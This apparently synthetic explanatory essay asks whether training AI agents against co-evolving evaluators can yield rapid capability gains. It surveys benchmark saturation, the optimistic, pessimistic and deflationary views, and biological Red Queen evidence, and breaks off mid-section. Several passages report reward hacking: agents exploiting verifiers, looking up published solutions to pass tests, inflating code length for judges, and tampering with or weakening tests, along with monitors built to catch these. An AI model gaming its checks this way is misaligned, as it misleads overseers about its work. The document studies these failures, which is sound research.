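# Can training AI agents against evaluators that improve with them produce rapid capability gains?

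## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model, together with the code that runs it, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action. Developers improve agents largely by having them attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the agents to raise the score. This works while better agents score higher, and it tends to stall once every version of the agent scores about the same.

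One proposal for getting past the stall is to let the scorer improve along with the agent. As the agent gets better, the scoring gets stricter or the problems get harder, in the hope that the agent always has something left to learn from. Researchers call this co-evolution. Many borrow the name "Red Queen" from biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species must constantly adapt just to keep up with rivals that are also adapting.

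### A coding agent and its test suite

A bug-fixing agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the software, then edits the code to try to fix it. Developers score the attempt by running the software's test suite, a set of small programs that each check one piece of behavior. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

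The test suite here is the evaluator, meaning whatever scores the agent's work. Other evaluators include a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second language model that grades essays, and an opponent in a game. The score is called the reward. It can be a single pass or fail after an hour's work, or the agent can receive one at every step.

The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The harness is everything else, including the prompts, the tools, and the control code that calls the model, executes its commands and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the usual formula, agent = model + harness. Some engineers use "harness" only for the control loop and call the instructions "scaffolding", but the broad sense is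 enough here.

Engineers can change a harness without changing the model's weights, and the effect can be large. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the grading (it rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…") and in the task descriptions. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive harness. Changes to both the harness and the evaluator contributed to this gain, while the weights stayed the same.

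### Why a fixed evaluator stops helping

A fixed evaluator stays the same as the agent improves. Suppose developers use 100 tests to choose between candidate versions of the bug-fixing agent. Early on, three candidates pass 30, 45 and 60 tests, and keeping the third is almost certainly right. Some months later, every candidate passes between 98 and 100, and choosing by score is little better than choosing at random.

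Agents do not behave identically from run to run, so each score carries some noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard approximation for the standard error of a score *s* on *n* tests, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a candidate that passes 98 of 100 tests, this gives 1.4 percentage points. To be 95% confident that a rival is really better, the developers need a gap of about 2.7 points, so even a perfect score, only 2 points higher, would not be enough.

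The noise in a measured pass rate is smaller near 100% than near 50%, where the standard error is 5 points, but the room for improvement shrinks faster than the noise does. Suppose an edit halves the agent's failures. If that raises the pass rate from 50% to 75%, about 27 tests per candidate are enough for the expected gap to clear the 95% threshold. The same halving from 98% to 99% requires more than 1,100 tests per candidate, about forty times as many.

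Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level anyone has observed. By their index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation. The index is more cautious than the calculation above because it counts 100 tests as if they were only 10. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling. This distinction matters for any claim about co-evolution because when an agent stops improving, the evaluator may no longer be able to tell better agents from worse ones, or the agent may have reached the limit of its ability. A better evaluator is an obvious fix only for the first problem.

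Training has the same problem for a slightly different reason. In a common family of methods, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts pass, none is above average. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training language models at scale, points out that the task then contributes a gradient of exactly zero, so it doesn't change the weights. With eight attempts per task, this happens to fewer than one task in a hundred at a 50% pass rate, but to about 85 in a hundred at 98%.

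*DAPO* restores the signal by continuing to sample and discarding the tasks on which every attempt had the same outcome, but this requires more attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one pass and one failure on a task with pass rate *p*, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1. This number rises from 3 at a 50% pass rate to 50 at 98%.

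Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who developed one co-evolving system, claim that no self-improving agent can become better than its test can detect. This seems right about which agents get selected, but it is too strong as a claim about ability. If two agents both pass 100 tests, one may still be far better than the other. But the process would not favor the better one, so any improvement beyond what the tests can detect would be luck.

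A fixed evaluator can also be wrong well before it saturates. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Further selection on that test would have pushed the agent away from better answers.

People usually respond to a saturated test by writing a harder one, so co-evolution is not the only solution. The case for it depends on whether an automatic process can write harder tests faster, more cheaply or for longer than people can.

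### Changing the weights and changing the harness

Writers use phrases like "self-improving agent" for two quite different procedures. For example, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*) of model and harness, and counts the agent as having evolved if either changes. That definition is reasonable for a survey, but it groups very different experiments together.

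In agent-level reinforcement learning, the model works through a whole task, acting and observing over many steps, and the evaluator scores the result. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, notes that the reward may depend on the final outcome alone or on intermediate steps as well. A training program then adjusts the model's weights so that action sequences with high rewards become more likely. After thousands of scored repair attempts, the bug-fixing agent is more likely to take the kinds of actions that led to passing tests.

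Agent-code search changes an agent's harness while keeping the model's weights frozen. The search program starts with one working agent and asks a language model to edit its code. The edit might, for example, add an instruction to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or a tool for searching the codebase. The program runs the edited agent on the benchmark, saves it in an archive with its score, picks a promising entry to edit next, and repeats. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this type as coding agents that edit their own codebases, growing a tree of self-modifications.

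*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known "Red Queen" system of 2026, which searches for better agent code and leaves the weights of the underlying commercial models unchanged. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about training. Better agent code gets more out of an existing model, but the frozen model presumably limits how far that can go, and the next model may do the same things without the added code. Reinforcement learning can in principle build abilities into the model itself, but each round costs more, and the effects of a bad evaluator end up in the weights, where they can't be removed by deleting a line of code.

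### What changes: the judge, the opponent or the tasks

"The evaluator improves" is also ambiguous, because at least three things can change while an agent learns. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

The judge can change, so that the same work would get a different score. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, for instance, a language-model reviewer grades the coding agent's patches, and a better reviewer can replace it at set checkpoints.

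The opponent can change while the rules for winning stay the same. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a language model to evolve small programs, called warriors, that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. Each round adds one more warrior to the simulation, according to Sakana AI's page on the project, so a new warrior faces stronger opposition than its predecessors did, under the same rules for winning.

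The supply of tasks can also change. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model in two roles, which the literature often calls proposer and solver. The proposer plants a bug in a real piece of software and the solver tries to repair it. This is self-play, a term that covers training against copies of oneself and training on problems one has written oneself. The reward encourages the proposer to plant bugs that the solver can repair only some of the time. A bug that the solver repairs in 10% of attempts scores 0.82, one that it repairs half the time scores 0.10, and one that it always or never repairs scores −0.8. A malformed bug scores −1. The tests that decide whether a repair worked come from the original software, and the system restores them before scoring in case the solver has tampered with them.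 The proposer has some influence over the evaluation because it picks which of those tests define the bug, but the requirement that all the chosen tests pass never changes.

A system may change one of these and hold the others fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* includes one experiment, on designing reward functions for walking and jumping, in which only the tasks change. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Wei and colleagues cite as a model for their work, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent kept getting stronger while the unchanging rules of the game determined the result exactly. A proof checker can also stay fixed indefinitely without saturating, as long as someone keeps supplying harder theorems.

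A changing judge is the riskiest of the three because it changes what a score means. If an agent scored 70% under last month's judge and scores 70% under this month's stricter one, it has probably improved. If the new judge only favors different qualities, the agent may not have improved. Drift is the movement of the standard away from what its designers meant to measure. The usual protection is a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. A new judge must perform better on these examples than the old one before replacing it. For the bug-fixing agent, an anchor might be a few hundred patches that experienced engineers have already accepted or rejected.

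Strict co-evolution also requires influence in both directions. Zong and colleagues require at least two units that each change and keep reshaping each other's development, so interaction alone is not enough. A list of increasingly hard tasks written in advance does not qualify, because the agent's actions don't change it.

### The question in two parts

The first part is whether co-evolution raises capability more than a fixed evaluator would at matched compute. Matched compute means that both methods use the same total computation, including evaluation. A co-evolving system must produce new judges or tasks, check the judges against the anchor, and rescore old candidates whenever a judge changes. Iacob and colleagues say that evaluation accounts for almost all of their system's computation, so leaving it out would make the method look much more efficient than it is. The final measurement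 also needs a held-out judge, one that played no part in training or selection, because an agent's score from the judge it trained with is weak evidence of its wider capability.

The second part of the question is whether the gains would be fast and sustained, which a yes to the first part doesn't settle. Suppose that, on equal budgets, the co-evolved bug-fixer repairs 66% of held-out bugs and the fixed-evaluator version repairs 60%. That is a real advantage, but the co-evolved version might still improve no further. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) similarly distinguishes repeated optimization from recursive improvement, in which today's gains make a system better at producing the next ones. It finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but that the studies do not establish reliably accelerating improvement.

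Both parts need to be compared with ordinary scaling, which could explain the entire gain. Ordinary scaling means gains from more compute, more data, larger models or longer reasoning, with people updating the evaluators in the usual way between rounds. It could account for the six-point advantage above if the co-evolved agent saw more bugs or thought longer about each one. To test this, experimenters give both methods the same resources, let the rival method use them as well as it can (including on a harder test suite written by people), and check whether a gap remains on the held-out judge. If no gap remains, ordinary scaling would have produced the same gain.

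Zong and colleagues formally define open-ended growth as adaptive capability that tends to infinity as time does, which no finite experiment can observe. A more usable definition is improvement that continues on independent measures, with no detectable ceiling, as the process runs longer. The ceiling, or asymptote, is the score a method approaches as compute grows without limit. Suppose that with each doubling of compute the bug-fixer's held-out score goes 50, 58, 62, 64, 65. The gains halve every time, which points to a ceiling of about 66 rather than open-ended growth. A run that goes 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 shows no ceiling yet. Since a percentage cannot pass 100, a long experiment needs a measure that leaves room for improvement, such as the length of the jobs an agent can finish. Even then, a rising curve shows only that growth had not stopped by the end of the longest run, although a plateau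 can show that it has stopped.

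## Three views of what improving evaluators can do

Researchers who agree that a fixed evaluator eventually stops helping can still disagree about what happens when the evaluator improves too. Some expect the limit on the agent's capabilities to rise with the evaluator. Others expect both to stop improving, or the agent's scores to gradually lose most of their meaning. A third, more modest possibility is that the method works, but only as a cheaper way of doing what developers already do when they scale up their models and write new tests.

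Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and much of the best material comes from papers written for other purposes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops AI models at Alibaba, accepts the pessimists' premises but argues for the optimists' conclusion.

### The ceiling lifts

The optimistic case has four steps:

1. A fixed evaluator puts a ceiling on what selection can find.
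2. Judging work is often easier than producing it, so a judge can usefully grade an agent as capable as itself.
3. A more capable agent also makes a better judge.
4. Each can therefore raise the other. A better judge selects a better agent, that agent supplies the next judge, and the ceiling moves up each time.

Iacob and colleagues, who built the Red Queen Gödel Machine on this kind of reasoning, argue mostly for the ceiling and the final step. They also note that developers can often test a judge where they can't test a writer. No benchmark can score a newly written scientific paper, but developers can check a reviewer's verdicts against known accept-or-reject decisions on past papers. They can then use the better reviewer to improve the writer.

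Clune (2019) explains in *AI-GAs* why developers cannot simply start with a test so hard that no agent will ever saturate it. He uses an example from Stanley and Lehman, two researchers on open-ended evolution. Anyone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get nowhere, because the test gives no signal until something about as intelligent as a child exists. POET, a system that Clune helped design, therefore generates obstacle courses for simulated robots and keeps only those that are neither too hard for all of the robots nor too easy for any of them.

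Clune's wider argument comes from the history of machine learning. Engineers used to design the visual features, such as edges and textures, that image-recognition programs relied on. From about 2012, programs that learned their own features overtook the older ones. He expects learned training environments, including the reward functions that define success in them, to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. That seems a reasonable extrapolation, but the image programs learned their features from pictures that people had labeled. People still defined the right answers, and co-evolution proposes to automate that step.

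*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) starts instead by defining a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if its products stay both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the system's *T*-th product after seeing the first *t*. Novelty means that for any *t* and any *T* > *t*, there is a later product *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], so an observer who stops studying keeps meeting products that are harder to predict. Learnability means that E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, so seeing more products always makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because an observer who has learned the distribution has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails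 on learnability.

By this definition, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended either, since an observer could eventually learn everything in the dataset. Hughes and colleagues predicted that scaling on passively collected data "will soon plateau", and said that a self-improving system needs a scalable way to evaluate its own performance. The large improvement in models since 2024 doesn't settle the prediction, because much of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Zong and colleagues similarly say that fixed tasks and feedback limit self-improvement, and they rank systems by how many human-made constraints each has shed.

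None of this shows that the judge in particular has to change. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended within its game, even though the rules that determine the winner are fixed.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The optimistic case depends heavily on this claim, and researchers have found ways to measure whether it holds. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a model's generation accuracy as the chance that a single answer is right, and its verification accuracy as the chance that a selection rule picks a right answer from *n* attempts. If verification accuracy is higher, the model has a positive generation-verification gap and can learn from its own selected answers.

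The selection rule can be as crude as a majority vote. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, so training on the vote's answers can improve the model. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right 32% of the time, and training on its answers will make the model worse.

Some problems are inherently harder to solve than to check, whether or not a language model is involved. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points takes moments, but finding one could require searching through as many as 60 quadrillion candidates.

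*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which uses this problem as an example, defines a verifier as a model that scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by at least some margin δ. It proves that a language model whose output probabilities double as its scores can learn to meet this standard even if its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. So a model that finds a correct route once in a million tries might learn to grade routes perfectly and still find one only a few times in a million.

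This result supports the optimists less than it seems to. It shows that judging can be easier to learn than doing the task, but also that an agent can improve at one without improving at the other. Co-evolution requires the two skills to be different enough that a judge can grade agents as capable as itself, but related closely enough that a better agent is also a better judge.

Some evidence suggests that they rise together. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap across several families of language models. The smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all verification methods, even though they got a fair number of answers right. Medium and large models always had one when they reasoned step by step before scoring, and with some methods the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. But the paper compared finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that an agent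 becomes a better judge by being selected as an agent.

The claim that judging is easier is still the weakest premise of the optimistic case, because it depends so much on the task. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, judging is becoming harder than writing, because models now write whole software projects faster than anyone can check them. The Qwen Team had a language-model agent grade such projects and compared its choices with the results of each project's original tests. When asked to pick the best of up to four versions, the agent agreed with the tests 58% of the time with an early set of instructions and 67% with the best set. A random choice among four would agree about 25% of the time, so the agent was useful but far from reliable. It sometimes read the code without running it, fixed the bugs before grading, or made excuses for failing tests.

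Facts are another difficult case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap between generation and verification on factual questions, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It also cites a theory by Huang and colleagues that repeated self-improvement makes a model's generation and verification converge. If that is right, self-improvement gradually closes the gap it depends on.

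The best reply is that selection can work with a mediocre judge. Suppose a judge sees one patch from each of two agents and prefers the better agent's patch only 60% of the time. Over 100 independent comparisons, a majority of its verdicts will favor the better agent with about 97% probability. Developers can also give the judge things the agent lacks, like a reference solution or more time to run the code. But the 97% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge prefers longer patches and the worse agent tends to write them, more comparisons can make the wrong answer look more certain.

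### The loop stalls or drifts

The pessimistic case has more parts, and its sources mostly set out to diagnose particular failures, not to reject co-evolution:

1. Information about what is correct must enter the loop from outside, because processing what a model already has cannot create it.
2. A learned judge only approximates what people want, and an agent under enough pressure to score well will find the places where the approximation fails.
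3. Selection cannot pick out improvements smaller than the noise in the judge's scores.
4. An agent can keep beating a rival without getting better at anything else.
5. The loop will therefore stall when its scores stop carrying information, or drift when they carry the wrong information.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) derives the claim about information from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let *X* be the capability that a model is trying to acquire, *P*ₜ its weights at round *t*, and *Q*ₜ the training data it generates. The mutual information I(*X*; *P*ₜ) measures how much information the weights contain about *X*. Since the model produces *Q*ₜ from its own weights plus random noise, I(*X*; *Q*ₜ) ≤ I(*X*; *P*ₜ). Training on that data cannot add information about *X* to the weights, so I(*X*; *P*ₜ₊₁) ≤ I(*X*; *P*ₜ). Similarly, a student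 who has learned the wrong gender for a French noun, and who has no dictionary, teacher or French text, won't discover the mistake by quizzing herself.

The same reasoning applies to judges. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge that had to infer the grading standards from a conversation, with no outside standards to check against. Its grading got worse even though the work it graded stayed the same.

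*The Verification Horizon* argues that training leads agents to exploit their verifiers. People rarely know everything they want in advance. Someone who asks for a sign-up form may realize only on seeing it that it should reject duplicate email addresses. Any verifier, whether a test suite or a learned judge, is therefore a proxy for what the person wants. Training widens the gap between the proxy and the real goal, because the agent learns to satisfy the proxy and also to exploit the places where the two differ.

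The Qwen Team found that when judges graded web pages from source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that clicked through the working page avoided that particular problem.

According to the paper, a good verifier must be scalable, faithful to what people want, and robust against an agent trying to fool it, but most existing verifiers have only two of these properties. Software tests scale and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges scale and cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but developers can't hire enough of them to grade a training run. This is why the paper's title refers to a "horizon", which recedes as the agent approaches it.

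The paper concludes that verification *must* co-evolve with the agent because a series of temporary judges can do what no permanent judge can, even though each new judge is another proxy. This seems right, but the approach requires developers to repair the judge about as fast as the agent learns to exploit it, and to be able to tell whether each repair worked.

When agents train against rivals, each new strategy can beat the last without any overall progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that plays rock loses to one that plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock, so after three rounds the players are back where they started.

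The premise about information is the weakest, even though it rests on a theorem. The theorem applies only to a loop that receives no outside signal, and serious systems usually receive one. For example, the Red Queen Gödel Machine has its human-labeled anchor, and the bug-planting system of Wei and colleagues has the original software's tests.

The outside signal can come from software instead of people. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model with rewards from a program verifier, which checks mathematically that code meets its specification. The model's score on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programming, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. An integrity audit can overrule the verifier, presumably because an agent could otherwise get its proof accepted by weakening the specification. Because the verifier stays fixed, the experiment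 supports learning from an outside check but provides little evidence about co-evolving judges.

A lack of new information also matters less than it sounds. The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position, so a program that has the rules already has all the information it needs to play well, but AlphaZero still needed a huge amount of computation to get from the rules to strong play. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper that is otherwise skeptical about self-improvement in language models, makes the general point that computation can't create information about the outside world but can make information a system already holds more accessible.

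The pessimists' best reply is that most valuable work isn't like chess. Thought alone won't reveal what a particular customer wants from a sign-up form. An accept-or-reject label carries at most one bit, so an anchor of 300 labeled patches supplies at most 300 bits about what engineers want, however long the loop runs. Those bits may still help a lot, because a pre-trained model has already learned much about engineers' preferences from human writing. But if information is in neither the model nor the labels, the loop can learn it only as fast as people supply new judgments.

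### It works, but it is ordinary scaling

The deflationary case accepts that co-evolving systems can beat fixed evaluators:

1. Developers already replace saturated tests, repair exploited ones and retrain reward models, the learned models that score an agent's output.
2. A co-evolving system does the same job automatically, using the same outside sources of truth.
3. Its advantage is therefore that each update costs less.
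4. Compute, data and model size still set the pace of improvement, so cheaper updates leave the trend where it was.

The claim about current practice is easy to support. When the Qwen Team trained an agent to fix bugs, some runs passed the tests by looking up the published solution. Only about 4% of runs retrieved solution material, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all runs, so training would have encouraged the habit. The team added a monitor that checks each attempt and penalizes suspicious shortcuts. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches new attempts for shortcuts the monitor misses, and the next version of the monitor covers the recurring ones.

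On average across three benchmarks, the monitored agent fixed 61% of bugs without a flagged shortcut, compared with 40% for an unmonitored agent. The plain pass rate, which counts shortcuts as successes, was lower with the monitor (61% against 69%), so anyone judging by the original tests alone would have picked the wrong agent. However, the same monitor was used both in training the agent and in scoring the fixes, so some of the difference in clean fixes could come from shortcuts it missed.

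Developers also have routine defenses against model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models after pre-training, calls model collapse "an outdated worry". According to the lecture, it mostly affects loops with a single model and no filtering, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. On the deflationary view, ordinary engineering already prevents most of the problems pessimists fear, and it already produces most of the gains optimists hope for.

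Two arguments about self-improving AI partly fit this view, although neither takes a position on co-evolving evaluators. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He also notes a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive. A system that only makes one number harder to saturate would not close that gap.

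In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They think human and organizational change will limit how fast society feels the effects, however. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

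This observation gives some reason to doubt the deflationary view. If ordinary scaling has done much less for open-ended work partly because good evaluators are lacking, better evaluators could produce gains that scaling has not. Kapoor and colleagues don't attribute the difference to a lack of evaluators, though, and agents may simply be bad at research.

The weakest premise of the deflationary case is that making evaluators easier to update would not change the trend. Suppose each round of development takes ten weeks, and developers spend four of them building and checking new tests while all other work stops. If automation eliminated those four weeks, developers could complete a round every six weeks, or 67% more rounds per year. Progress would be 67% faster as long as each round still brought the same improvement.

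The best reply is that the rest of development rarely has to wait for new tests. One team can write next month's tests while another trains this month's model, in which case automating test-writing saves money but hardly any time. Even in the favorable example, the speedup happens only once. After test-writing time falls to zero, it can't be reduced further, so progress continues at a faster but constant rate. Whether evaluation is what holds developers up is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between coding, where tests are plentiful, and fields like scientific writing, where they are not.

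### Where the views part

Four disagreements separate the three views.

1. *Does rivalry produce general progress?* Optimists need an agent that improves against its judge or opponent to improve at other things too. Clune is an optimist about automated routes to general AI, but he thinks that self-play and co-evolution between agents have fallen short because the rest of the environment stays fixed. No amount of virtual soccer, he writes, will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. His remedy is to generate new environments as well as new rivals. Held-out tasks and opponents would show who is right.

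2. *Does the evaluator stay tied to the truth?* Iacob and colleagues prove a modest guarantee for their anchor. If every measured score is within η of the judge's exact score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the judge it replaces. With measurements accurate to 2 points, a seemingly better judge could therefore be up to 4 points worse. The guarantee covers only what the anchor measures, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also limits the judge to what the labels can capture. They would like to add other goals and keep the anchor as a "guardrail". That would leave the judge freer to improve, but also freer to drift in ways that the labels can't detect.

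3. *Does the ceiling move, or does the agent only reach it sooner?* A co-evolving system could be well ahead after a week and level with its rival after a year. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained on an automatically adjusted selection from 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. A larger agent and a larger set of tasks both helped it to handle a wider range of environments, and a deflationist would call that ordinary scaling. Iacob and colleagues concede that labeled data alone may put a ceiling on the judge, which would in turn limit the agent.

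4. *Do the gains compound?* Steady gains of 5 points a round would not be enough, while gains of 5, 6 and 7.2 points would suggest that each round was making the next one more productive. Lambert says that an intelligence explosion would need a closed loop, bigger improvements from each new model, and no friction that wears the process down. Iacob and colleagues expect a longer succession of stricter judges to compound the effect, but in an early account of their system they said that they had not yet run this at scale.

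## Red Queen dynamics in biology and simulated evolution

Biologists have studied co-evolution in fossils and in flasks of bacteria, and computer scientists have simulated it since about 1990. Their results bear mostly on whether rivalry makes competitors better in general or only better at beating each other.

### Van Valen's hypothesis

For his 1973 paper on extinction, "A New Evolutionary Law", Van Valen collected the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, such as genera and families, and plotted how many survived to each age. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives the example of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. Of 180 brachiopod families that lasted at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million. On a logarithmic scale, the points in between fall close to a straight line, as they did for most of the other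 groups he plotted.

A straight line on this scale means that the risk of extinction does not depend on age, so a family that had lasted 200 million years was as likely to disappear in the next million as one that had lasted 20 million. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as *N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−*λt*), where *N*₀ is the starting number of groups, *N*(*t*) is the number left after *t* million years, and *λ* is the extinction rate per million years. A fall from 180 brachiopod families to 4 over 240 million years gives a *λ* of about 0.016, so roughly 1.6% of the surviving families died out every million years, and half were gone after about 44 million years (ln 2/*λ*).

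Van Valen called this the law of constant extinction. The rate varied between groups, but he later wrote in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that, within the error of the data, it was constant in all or almost all groups whose members had similar ecology.

The pattern is puzzling because natural selection should make species better adapted over time, so one might expect old lineages to be harder to wipe out. Van Valen proposed that a species' competitors, predators and parasites also evolve, so its surroundings get worse about as fast as it adapts. He thought of species as dividing up a limited supply of resources, so one species' gain is a loss to others. His hypothesis is named after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do ...".

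The hypothesis by itself therefore predicts that species keep changing while their chances of survival stay the same, which does not require any rise in absolute ability. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen did not deny that species can improve, and that his data would look the same if every lineage were getting faster and stronger. The data would also look the same if every lineage were cycling through the same traits without improving. Anyone who expects "Red Queen dynamics" to make AI agents more capable needs a further reason to expect improvement rather than cycling.

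The law is also disputed. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, extinction rates have varied enormously, as mass extinctions show, and the fossil record rarely shows one species driving another extinct. Lions and hyenas have coexisted in Africa for roughly 3 million years, and neither has changed much in form. Solé is more sympathetic and cites fossil studies of mammals that support Van Valen. But Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species' Extinction?* (2025) reported on a University of Zurich study of 20,000 fossils, which found that younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out. None of this rules out the narrower claim that evolving rivals put pressure on each other, which biologists can test directly.

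### Arms races and how they end

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes a process closer to what AI researchers hope for, in which opponents evolve in response to each other. If predators evolve sharper eyesight, for example, better-camouflaged prey are more likely to survive, and the prey evolve better camouflage. If each adaptation keeps provoking another, the result can be runaway escalation. Unlike Van Valen's hypothesis, this account predicts that particular traits will move in a particular direction.

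Rivalry doesn't always take this form. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, distinguish three patterns:

- In *fluctuating* co-evolution, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common. Rare hosts then do better until they become common themselves, and the cycle repeats.
- In a *chase*, the host escapes by becoming different in any of many possible ways, and the parasite follows.
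- In *escalation*, each side does better by exceeding the other on a single scale. Camellias with thicker fruit walls, for example, favor weevils with longer snouts.

Only escalation is an arms race in the usual sense, and it can end when one side goes extinct, the two sides settle into an equilibrium, or extreme traits start to do more harm than good. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment on a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. At first the bacteria became more resistant and the phage more infectious. Later, new types kept replacing old ones, but overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising, apparently because greater resistance had begun to harm the bacteria more than it helped them. In soil, where nutrients are scarcer, the same two organisms showed only the fluctuating pattern.

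Other arms races end quickly. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, co-evolution in early laboratory studies typically lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of defense and counter-defense. It stopped when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect.

Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle gives one reason why an evolutionary arms race may be lopsided. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, but a fox that loses one only misses its dinner, so selection is stronger on the rabbit. The race between an AI agent and its evaluator could also become lopsided if one adapts much faster than the other.

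### Two experiments with microbes

*Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (Paterson et al., 2010) reports a rough biological analogue of comparing a fixed evaluator with a co-evolving one, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage that infects it. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes the two treatments. In one, the researchers moved 1% of the mixed culture to a new flask every 48 hours, so both organisms could evolve. In the other, they separated out the phage at each transfer and gave it fresh ancestral bacteria from frozen stocks, so only the phage could evolve from one transfer to the next.

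The phage's genes changed far faster when the bacteria could evolve too, and the genes involved in infection changed fastest. Co-evolving phage populations also diverged much more from one another, and this divergence correlated with the range of bacteria they could infect.

This is good evidence that an opponent that responds can keep selection going longer than one that doesn't. It is weaker evidence about ability, because genes can change quickly under any of the three patterns, including the fluctuating one. The divergence between populations suggests that each phage was adapting to its own bacteria as well as to bacteria in general. The experiment also had no treatment in which the bacteria changed on a schedule unaffected by the phage, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the bacteria's response and how much any changing opponent would have produced.

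The other experiment suggests a different conclusion. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on limited glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples regularly so they can later thaw ancestors to compete with their descendants. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) used these competitions to track fitness over 50,000 generations, or about 21 years.

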